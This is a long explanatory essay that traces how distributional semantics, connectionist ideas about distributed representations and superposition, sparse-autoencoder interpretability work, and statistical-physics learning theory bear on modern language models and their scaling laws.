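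"A Solution to Plato's Problem" uses a story about houses to explain how compressing word counts into fewer dimensions helps. Jack gives Jill his estimates of the distances between three houses, 5, 5 and 8, and then mentions that all three stand on a straight road. The two shorter distances must therefore add up to the longest, so Jill corrects the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Compressing noisy word counts makes them correct one another in a similar way. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom occur in the same passage, but both occur with "cars", and the compression uses this indirect evidence to bring them closer together.

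The test had 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each with four possible answers. The program chose the answer whose vector had the highest cosine with the vector of the word in the question. It got 64.4 per cent right. A large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges averaged 64.5 per cent, and random guessing would get 25 per cent.

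The program's score depended heavily on compression. Corrected for guessing, it was 52.5 per cent with about 300 dimensions, 16 per cent with no compression and 13 per cent with two or three dimensions. Landauer and Dumais found the best size by trying many on the test itself, which favours the program slightly, but scores were good over a fairly broad range around 300. According to Lenci, other programs later answered every question correctly. Harris's expectation about synonyms had come true, although counting neighbours without compression would have been a poor way to show it.

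### What word2vec learns

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors without making a table of counts. Its best-known version starts with random vectors and learns to distinguish real pairs, made of a word and one of its neighbours, from fake pairs, in which the neighbour is drawn at random. It scores each pair by the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Training raises the dot product for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

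Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out where this process leads. They set the slope of the training objective to zero and solved for the best dot product:

dot product = PMI − log k

Here k is the number of fake pairs for every real one. The coffee example shows why the formula holds. If k is 5, the 100 real pairs with "coffee" come with 500 fake ones. "Cup" makes up 2 per cent of all neighbours, so about 10 of the fakes pair "coffee" with "cup". The training data therefore contains this pair 20 times as a real one and about 10 times as a fake, so the odds that it is real are about 2 to 1. The best dot product is the logarithm of those odds, which is about 1 in base 2. The formula gives the same answer, since the PMI of 3.3 minus log2 5 (about 2.3) is also about 1.

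Computational linguists had been calculating tables of PMI since about 1990, and word2vec was approximating one, though nobody had designed it to. It factorizes the table, finding two smaller tables of vectors whose products reproduce the large one. The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every pair to take its ideal value. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, with k set to 5, vectors of 500 numbers fell short of the best possible value of the objective by 36 per cent and vectors of 1,000 numbers by about 7 per cent.

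word2vec became famous for analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Levy and Goldberg's compressed PMI tables did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies. Lenci reports that later comparisons found no significant difference once researchers had tuned the counting methods carefully. The neural network was convenient, but most of the information about meaning was already in the counts.

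*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada et al., 2025) supports this more directly. It derives a closed-form solution for how a close approximation to word2vec trains, using only the statistics of the text and the training settings. The word vectors acquire one direction at a time, and in a model trained on Wikipedia, the most important directions corresponded to recognisable topics.

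### Opposites, sentences and inferences

The weak claim is that neighbours reveal similarity, but it doesn't specify what kind. In one model that Lenci describes, the word closest to "smart" is "dumb", ahead of "clever". Opposites have close vectors because people use them in much the same sentences. The result also depends on which neighbours are counted. Counting only the nearest few words puts "violin" near "guitar", while counting over a wider stretch puts it near "music". Performance also varies with the kind of word. The best models' similarity scores reached correlations of 0.8 or more with human ratings on some tests, but no model got above 0.4 on a large set of verbs.

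Similarity is also a weak basis for reasoning. If John has a dog, he has an animal, but it doesn't follow that he has a cat. "Dog" is close to both words, so closeness alone can't show which inference is valid. Sentences were also difficult to represent. Researchers often added the vectors of a sentence's words, which gives "A dog bites a man" and "A man bites a dog" the same vector. They struggled to beat addition with more elaborate methods, and Lenci called composition, the building of sentence meanings from word meanings, the bottleneck of the whole approach.

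Large language models have overcome many of the limits of earlier word vectors. They take account of word order and compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, so "mouse" gets one vector beside "cheese" and another beside "keyboard". In pretraining they still learn from nearby words, by predicting the next one. The linguists of the 1950s predicted that words found in similar contexts would have similar meanings, and their hypothesis deserves credit for that. But it did not imply that a network could learn composition and reasoning from text, which was a later discovery to which new network designs and reinforcement learning also contributed.

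### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the best-known argument against the strong claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Because a text contains only the forms, they conclude that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning, however much text it receives.

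Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult and asks about the other's experience of building one, and later asks for help using some sticks to fight off a bear. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no idea what coconuts or sticks are.

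Bender and Koller's second example is a system trained on a vast amount of Java code but never shown the programs' inputs or outputs. They argue that it could write plausible code but could not work out what a program does when it runs.

One dispute is whether real text has as little connection to meaning as the argument requires. People write down instructions, observations and results, and programmers often include tests that state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller accept that such tests would give a learner a weak link to meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill and colleagues, proves that a learner can use such statements to work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. If values depend on context, as they do in most programming languages and in English,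 in some cases no learner can do this.

A second dispute is over what would count as failure. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can often predict what a program will output. That counts against the practical part of the octopus story, although the octopus overheard only two people and a language model trains on the writing of millions. The leading models are also a poor test of the argument, because Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, and many leading models also train on images and the results of running code. Better performance can't settle the part of the dispute that depends on the definition of meaning, because someone who defines meaning as a link to the world can accept everything a chatbot does and still deny that it understands.

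### Colours, cities and months

Even if a model can't learn from text what red looks like, it might learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the arrangement of colour words inside text-trained models with a standard colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

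Text contains maps as well. In 2009, the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan applied Landauer and Dumais's method to newspapers and recovered the approximate positions of large American cities, because newspapers tend to mention nearby cities together. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested a much larger model in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained probes, which are small models that read a property out of a network's activity, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. With the largest Llama 2 model, the probes accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in position for places around the world, but only about 36 per cent for places within New York City. (A probe shows that the information is present, and finding out whether the model uses it takes other experiments.)

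Karkada and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for such patterns. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that this regularity arranges the months' word vectors in a circle. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence containing two months. It survived because, in line with Harris's point about shared neighbours, other words that vary with the seasons carry the same information.

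An internal map doesn't determine which place on Earth each point refers to. Rotating the whole map leaves the distances unchanged, so Gurnee and Tegmark had to give their probes many true coordinates to line it up. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a model needs to connect words to what they refer to. They gave models a few examples of a word such as "left" in a small text grid, then tested related words such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often work out words it had not been shown. The training text lacked reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, but the structure the model had learned from that text let it pick up much of this link from a few examples.

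### Where text tells least

Two studies from 2025 compared models with people over a much wider range of concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues asked a language model and a model that also handled images to pick the odd one out of three objects, collecting 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. Sixty-six dimensions described each model's choices well, and most made sense to people, such as whether something is an animal or food. This fits the weak claim, since the task tests only similarity.

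In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with those of thousands of people. The ratings covered features such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience what it refers to through each sense, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones. A likely reason is that people seldom write down the details of physical actions, such as how hard to grip an egg.

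Models also trained on images matched people more closely on features related to vision. This might not have surprised Firth, since Brunila and LaViolette note that in 1957 he recommended using pictures alongside definitions and lists of a word's usual neighbours.

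## Is a network's knowledge spread across many units?

Landauer and Dumais's program described each word with about 300 numbers. A word's meaning lay in the whole list, and no single number stood for "car" or "brakes". A decade earlier, in *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) had proposed that brains and artificial networks could hold all their concepts this way. They were leading connectionists, researchers who tried to explain thinking with networks of simple units. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. A local code instead gives each concept its own unit.

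Neuroscientists call the extreme local code the "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. It began as a joke, according to Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. A later experiment found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

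One argument for distributed codes is that they can represent more concepts with the same number of units. With ten units that are either on or off, a local code can represent ten concepts, one per unit, while a distributed code that uses every combination of on and off can represent 2^10 = 1,024. However, the distributed code can show only one of these concepts at a time, because switching on the units for two patterns at once produces a third pattern, which may mean something else. A local code can show all ten of its concepts together.

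A more surprising argument in the chapter is that vague units can give precise answers. Suppose each unit responds whenever a dot falls inside its own circular zone on a page. Larger zones make each unit less specific, but every dot then falls inside more zones, and the combination of active units locates it more accurately:

accuracy ∝ number of units × radius^(k − 1)

k is the number of properties that describe a feature, which is 2 for a dot on a page. For an edge in three-dimensional space, k is 6, so doubling the radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate. The method stops working when several dots lie close together, because they activate the same units. Hinton and colleagues concluded that it needs sparse features, meaning that few are present at once.

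### Apes, onions and missing units

If a network's knowledge is spread across many units, the network should generalise to similar items without any extra mechanism, lose its knowledge gradually as it is damaged, and sometimes confuse similar items. In the chapter's example of generalisation, a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions then expects gorillas to like them too.

A small calculation shows how this could happen in a network. Suppose each ape is represented by four active units, three shared by all apes and one unique to that ape. The score for "likes onions" is the sum of the weights from these four units, and all weights start at 0. To learn whether an ape likes onions, the network changes the four weights equally until the score is 1 if it does or 0 if it doesn't.

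| Facts learned | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Then: gibbons do not | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Both facts, and that orangutans do not, repeated until all are right | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

Gorillas score 0.75 after the first fact because they share three of the four weights that changed. The fact about gibbons lowers the shared weights. This correctly makes onions less likely for gorillas, but it also damages what the network had learned about chimpanzees. With repetition, most of the weight moves to the chimpanzee's own unit. Gorillas end up with a lower score than at first, but still above 0, as Hinton and colleagues expected. With one unit for each ape, gorillas would have stayed at 0 throughout, and chimpanzees at 1.

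In a test of damage, a network of 80 units learned to connect 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings, giving the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one of the 20 units in the middle typically made several words slightly less reliable and caused 140 errors in 10,000 tests. If each middle unit had stood for one word, removing it would have wiped out that word and caused about 500 errors. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network gave the exact meaning of another word. People with deep dyslexia, which can follow brain damage, make similar mistakes, such as reading "peach" as "apricot".

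Both predictions needed correcting for later networks. Interference can be far worse than occasional confusion. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network sums that added one, then sums that added two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. Developers still mix old data into new training to limit this. As for damage, engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance, but some weights are indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues deleted one of Llama 7B's roughly seven billion weights, and the model could no longer write sensible text.

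### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The best-known attack on connectionism is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in different places. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a pattern of activity has no such parts, so a network could be capable of one thought but not the other. They added that a network designed to have parts and rules for combining them would be an ordinary symbol system that happened to run on units, and connectionism would have explained nothing new about the mind.

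Hinton and colleagues had seen part of the problem two years earlier. Adding the patterns for "John", "loves" and "Mary" gives the same total for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", just as adding word vectors cannot show whether the dog or the man did the biting. They suggested using a separate pattern for each combination of a thing and its role, so that John as the lover differs from John as the loved, and adding these patterns to represent the sentence. Paul Smolensky gave this idea a full mathematical form in 1990. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that he had shown only that a network could be systematic, and that a theory of the mind should explain why people's thoughts have to be.

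For a long time, experiments supported the critics. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2018 that networks that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" nearly always failed on "jump twice". In 2023, they trained a standard kind of network on many small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people did.

Today's language models handle swapped sentences easily, so the objection was wrong if it meant that networks could never behave systematically. The weaker claim, that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematic behaviour, has held up better. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", and the models could not answer questions that required "B is A" unless the fact was in the prompt. Researchers still disagree about how networks behave systematically when they do. If a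 network has learned something like symbols and rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it implements the system they described.

### Five features in two dimensions

The connectionists knew that the choice of patterns mattered, but they could not see which patterns a large trained network had learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied which patterns networks learn, using networks small enough to draw.

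Some researchers treat a feature as a direction. The activity of two units is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each feature has an arrow on this plane, and a stronger feature moves the point further along its arrow. When several features are present, their arrows add up. The step from "man" to "woman" in word2vec is a direction of this kind, in a space with many more dimensions.

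Only two arrows on a plane can be at right angles to each other, so if every feature needed a direction free of overlap, two units could hold two features. Superposition means storing more features than that by letting the arrows overlap. In the experiment, a network had to squeeze the strengths of five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

output = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five strengths, W contains the five arrows, and b is an adjustable offset. Multiplying by W adds up the arrows, multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the total points along each one, and the last step changes negative results to zero.

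When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, represented by arrows at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. The next table shows the results when the arrows have length 1, the offset is −0.31, and the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon.

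| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A present, before the offset | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only A present, final output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C present, before the offset | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C present, final output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the offset removes all the interference, and slightly longer arrows would bring the output back to full strength. When A and C are both present, the output shows B, which is absent from the input, but neither A nor C.

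Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare. If each feature is present one time in ten, two or more coincide in about 8 per cent of cases, but if each is present half the time, they coincide in 81 per cent. Language suits this kind of storage, because very few tokens have anything to do with, say, Martin Luther King. Hinton and colleagues had found the same condition for their overlapping zones. But Elhage and colleagues also showed that without the last step of the formula, the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

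They also point out that "distributed" has had two meanings. For example, eight units can describe sixteen pictures of four shapes in four colours, with one unit for each shape and each colour. Four on-off units can also describe them, since they have 2^4 = 16 patterns. The eight-unit code breaks each picture down into independent properties, while the four-unit code represents more items than it has units. Only the four-unit code involves superposition. A network can also spread a feature over all its units without superposition, if the directions that represent its features are at right angles to each other but none lines up with a unit.

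Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. But the experimenters had invented the features, and nobody has a list of the features in a real language model.

### Recovering features from Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to extract such a list from the first network's activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then in public use.

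They began by running text through Claude and recording the activity halfway through the model, which gave one long list of numbers for each token. The autoencoder's first layer converts this list into a far longer one, with an entry for every candidate feature, and changes negative entries to zero. Its second layer gives each candidate an arrow and tries to rebuild Claude's activity by adding up the arrows, each multiplied by its entry. Training lowers this number:

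loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × Σ (feature strength × arrow length)

The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activity from thousands of meaningless fragments. The term includes arrow length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the arrows very long. Training doesn't specify what any feature means, so people or another model later read the passages in which a feature is strongest and describe what those passages have in common.

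The largest autoencoder had about 34 million candidate features. Each of the three autoencoders used fewer than 300 features per token on average and accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude's activity. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, including the misspelled name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

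To check whether the features were just individual units in Claude, the researchers compared a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder with every unit in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of these features, even the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Randomly chosen units were also harder to interpret than the features, and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. These results support the 1986 proposal in a model far larger than researchers could have trained then. Similar concepts also had similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Yosemite was further away. This fits the earlier example of the apes, which needed similar patterns for knowledge about one to carry over to another.

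The list of features was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. About 65 per cent of its candidate features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Rare concepts need large autoencoders, and the researchers estimated that finding a separate feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Larger autoencoders also divided concepts more finely. The smallest had a single San Francisco feature, which became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

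### What the connectionists did not foresee

The 1986 chapter required similar concepts to have similar patterns, but it did not predict that so many meaningful properties would each lie along a single direction. Smolensky came closer in 1990. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), he defined superposition as representing two things together by the sum of their separate patterns. Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image network. Adding the network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball gave roughly its activity for a picture of both. This also worked with photographs of a dog and a cat, but not when the researchers added the pixels instead of the activity.

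Some units are nearly local. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the fixed rule that each unit applies to its total input. Because the rule works on one unit at a time, it favours features that line up with single units, while a shortage of units favours features that share them. Their small networks developed both dedicated and shared units, often in the same layer. The researchers expect common features to get their own units more often than rare ones, which would explain why dedicated units seem to be scarce in language models.

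Other features can't be represented by a single direction. The months form a circle in word vectors, and researchers have found similar circles inside large language models. The order of the months around the circle carries information, unlike the order of unrelated features arranged in a pentagon. An account that treats overlap between features as only noise can't explain the months' order.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain the circle by dropping the assumption that features occur independently. They trained a network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia, using far fewer than 10,000 numbers. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their arrows overlap, seeing one helps the network recover the other. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words beside the months they occur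 with. Words also clustered by meaning when the network had only 200 numbers. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers but came back when training penalised large weights.

The idea that overlap can be useful is arguably an old one that researchers had set aside. Hinton and colleagues wrote that overlap causes interference when items are unrelated and generalisation when they are similar. The 2022 work concentrated on unrelated features, for which overlap is mostly harmful. The connectionists could not have known how much of the overlap in a real network would be useful.

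### The theory and the trouble with measuring

More recently, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits on how many features can be present at once and still be readable, for on-off features and the same kind of readout as in the pentagon example. If the features present are a random selection, the limit is on the order of d/log n, where d is the number of units and n the total number of features. If the readout must work for every possible selection, the limit falls to about the square root of d. For 10,000 units and a million features, the limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

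The number of units needed to read features from a network's activity depends on the method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that a single linear readout needs a number of units nearly proportional to the square of the number of features present. A search for the smallest set of features consistent with the activity needs fewer units, a number proportional to the number of features present, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the next layer of a network cannot run such a search in one step, so the activity may contain information that the network cannot easily use.

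These theorems assume that the arrows are known, but an autoencoder has to estimate them, and the true arrows aren't available to check the estimates against. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues barely let the arrows move from their random starting positions during training. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features, and finding out whether the network uses them requires interventions.

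Other results from 2025 were also disappointing. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large comparison only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests using autoencoder features and found that simple probes did better, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Probes need labelled examples of the property they detect, so autoencoders may still be more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to look for.

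## Which expectations from statistical physics came true?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list the parts of a network. Statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of large systems from that of their many small parts, manages without such a list. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules and nobody tracks them, yet the air obeys a one-line law:

pressure × volume = amount of gas × constant × temperature

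A large system can follow a simple law because random differences between its parts largely cancel. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically strays about 5 percentage points from half, and in a million tosses about 0.05 points. Physicists therefore often work out what an infinitely large system would do and apply the answer to a finite one. A network with millions of weights seemed suited to the same approach.

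Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated a network's possible settings as the states of a physical system, with training error in the role of energy:

probability of a setting ∝ e^(−error / T)

The temperature T stands for the noise in training. At low temperatures the network almost always ends up in a setting with few errors, and at high temperatures it wanders among settings. This work led researchers to expect that error would fall along a simple curve called a power law, and that learning would sometimes come in jumps, as when water freezes. Physics also gave them reason to think that many details of a network's design would hardly matter.

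### Steep curves in theory, shallow ones in practice

In a power law, error falls in proportion to 1/t^a, where t is the number of training examples and a is the exponent. Seung and colleagues derived a power law for networks with smoothly adjustable weights, and *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) worked out the exponents. With noiseless examples, a is 1 if only one setting of the machine is correct and 2 if a region of settings is. With noisy examples, a is 1/2 for a machine that gives definite answers. For a machine that answers at random with learned probabilities, a is 1, but the error falls towards a floor above zero. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proved that, for noiseless yes-or-no tasks, average surprise eventually falls as d/t for any architecture, where d is the number of adjustable weights.

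Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu ran a large test in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of each training set, starting with about a thousandth of the data and doubling the size each time. They searched for the best network at each size, and the work took roughly 50 years of processor time. Error followed power laws in every field, but with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

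| Exponent | Where it comes from | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Theory, many correct settings | 99% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | Theory, one correct setting | 90% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | Theory, noisy examples | 68% | 4 times |
| 0.35 | Steepest measured | 55% | 7 times |
| 0.128 | Measured for translation | 26% | 225 times |
| 0.07 | Shallowest measured | 15% | 20,000 times |

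Hestness and colleagues tried to match the theory's conditions more closely. They fixed the size of two translation networks, measured the same kind of error as the theorists and repeated the training from different random starts. The exponents rose to 0.36 and 0.30, still short of 0.5. They suspected that part of the gap arose because they could not control how the data were distributed or ensure that at least one setting of the network was fully correct. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope.

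Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to model size and computing power. The exponent was 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computing power:

loss = (constant / computing power)^0.050

With this exponent and no floor, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. The physicists were right about the shape of the curve but badly wrong about its steepness. With an exponent of 1, doubling the computing power would have halved the loss.

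### A floor under the loss

A formula that lets the loss fall toward zero cannot hold forever, because text has some entropy that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. They recommended using extra computing power mainly for larger models, so data would grow slowly, and the law for computing power would at some point predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion weights, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

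Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), included the floor from the start. They used the formula to plan Chinchilla, the text model that later compressed images and sound:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest achievable loss, which should correspond to the entropy of text. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when α and β are nearly equal, as they are in practice, the best ratio of tokens to weights barely changes with the compute budget.

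Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the computing power to train a model about five times as large on only about twice the data. Under the newer formula, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the earlier advice to the building of very large models such as GPT-3, which had too little data for their size by the later standard.

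The floor also changes what the exponents mean. Suppose α and β are both 0.35. Computing power is proportional to N × D, so N and D each grow as its square root, and the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.175. Ten times the computing power then removes about a third of that excess loss, and halving the excess takes about 50 times as much computing power, not a million times. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a tenfold increase lowers the loss only to 1.9, but this is a third of the possible improvement. The exponents for the excess loss are closer to the 1992 theory, though still well below it.

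The formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and tested it on larger ones that used up to 50 times as much computing power, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The law describes one training recipe at different sizes, so changing the recipe can break the trend. This may partly explain the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

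### Why are the exponents so small?

One explanation for power-law learning curves is that some situations are much rarer than others in the data. Suppose a learner has to master 1,000 situations and needs one example of each. If all are equally common, about 37 per cent remain unseen after 1,000 random examples and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. This decline is exponential, much faster than a power law. But words follow Zipf's law, under which a few are very common and many are rare, and other features of text may too. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that if the frequencies of situations fall with their rank k as 1/k^(1+β), the learning curve becomes a power law, because each increase in data covers a few more of the rare situations.

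In 2021, Marcus Hutter calculated that the exponent for a simple learner of this kind is β/(1+β). A β of 0.1 gives about 0.09, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for dataset size. The match is encouraging, but one can match almost any shallow curve by choosing β after seeing the measurement.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how a language model's loss falls with more training data, using a formula with no adjustable constants. The formula relies on two properties of the text, both measured before any training: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Roughly, a model can use a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in a finite sample. More data reduce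 the noise, so the model can use tokens further back, and the second property gives the resulting drop in loss. The predictions closely matched the curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The formula applies when data are the bottleneck, so it doesn't explain the exponent for model size.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation for how loss scales with model size based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They took the toy network that learned the pentagon, gave it up to 10,240 features, and added a setting that controls how many it stores. When the network stores only the most common features, its loss comes from the ones it leaves out, and follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the frequency of the i-th most common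 feature falls as 1/i^1.2, the loss falls with width (the number of dimensions) with an exponent of only 0.2.

When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlap between arrows. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap of two randomly chosen arrows of length 1 averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves this overlap, and the loss exponent is about 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues examined four families of public language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Their estimate for Chinchilla's family was 0.88 ± 0.06. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that models leave out rare features, because token frequencies have an exponent close to 1, which would then give a much flatter curve.

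The close match between the numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models in these families are also deeper, and the toy network has no layers that process the text. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion weights. Both explanations could be right, because one concerns data and the other width. A general theory would have to predict both exponents in advance. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no framework yet does so reliably across realistic settings, and add that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the training method.

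### Do the details matter?

Physicists use the word universality when different systems behave alike on a large scale. For example, a fluid at its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, has the same critical exponents as certain magnets. The renormalization group explains why by repeatedly zooming out and averaging over small details, which removes most differences between the systems.

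Scaling curves show something similar. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, which is why they compared their laws to the ideal gas law. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. As in Chinchilla's rule, data and model size should grow at the same rate, but the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as that rule prescribes for a given budget. Their scaling laws therefore had similar exponents but different constants. Exponents also vary with the kind of data, from 0.07 to 0.35, so any universality is limited to networks that learn similar things.

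Theorists also copied the physicists' method of taking a system to infinite size, but the first limit they chose was unhelpful. If the last layer's weights start at a size proportional to 1/√width, each weight in an infinitely wide network barely moves during training. The output still improves because many tiny changes add up, and the mathematics becomes solvable, but the network keeps its initial random features, whereas real networks learn new ones. If the last layer's weights instead start at a size proportional to 1/width, the other weights must move further, and an infinitely wide network can learn features.

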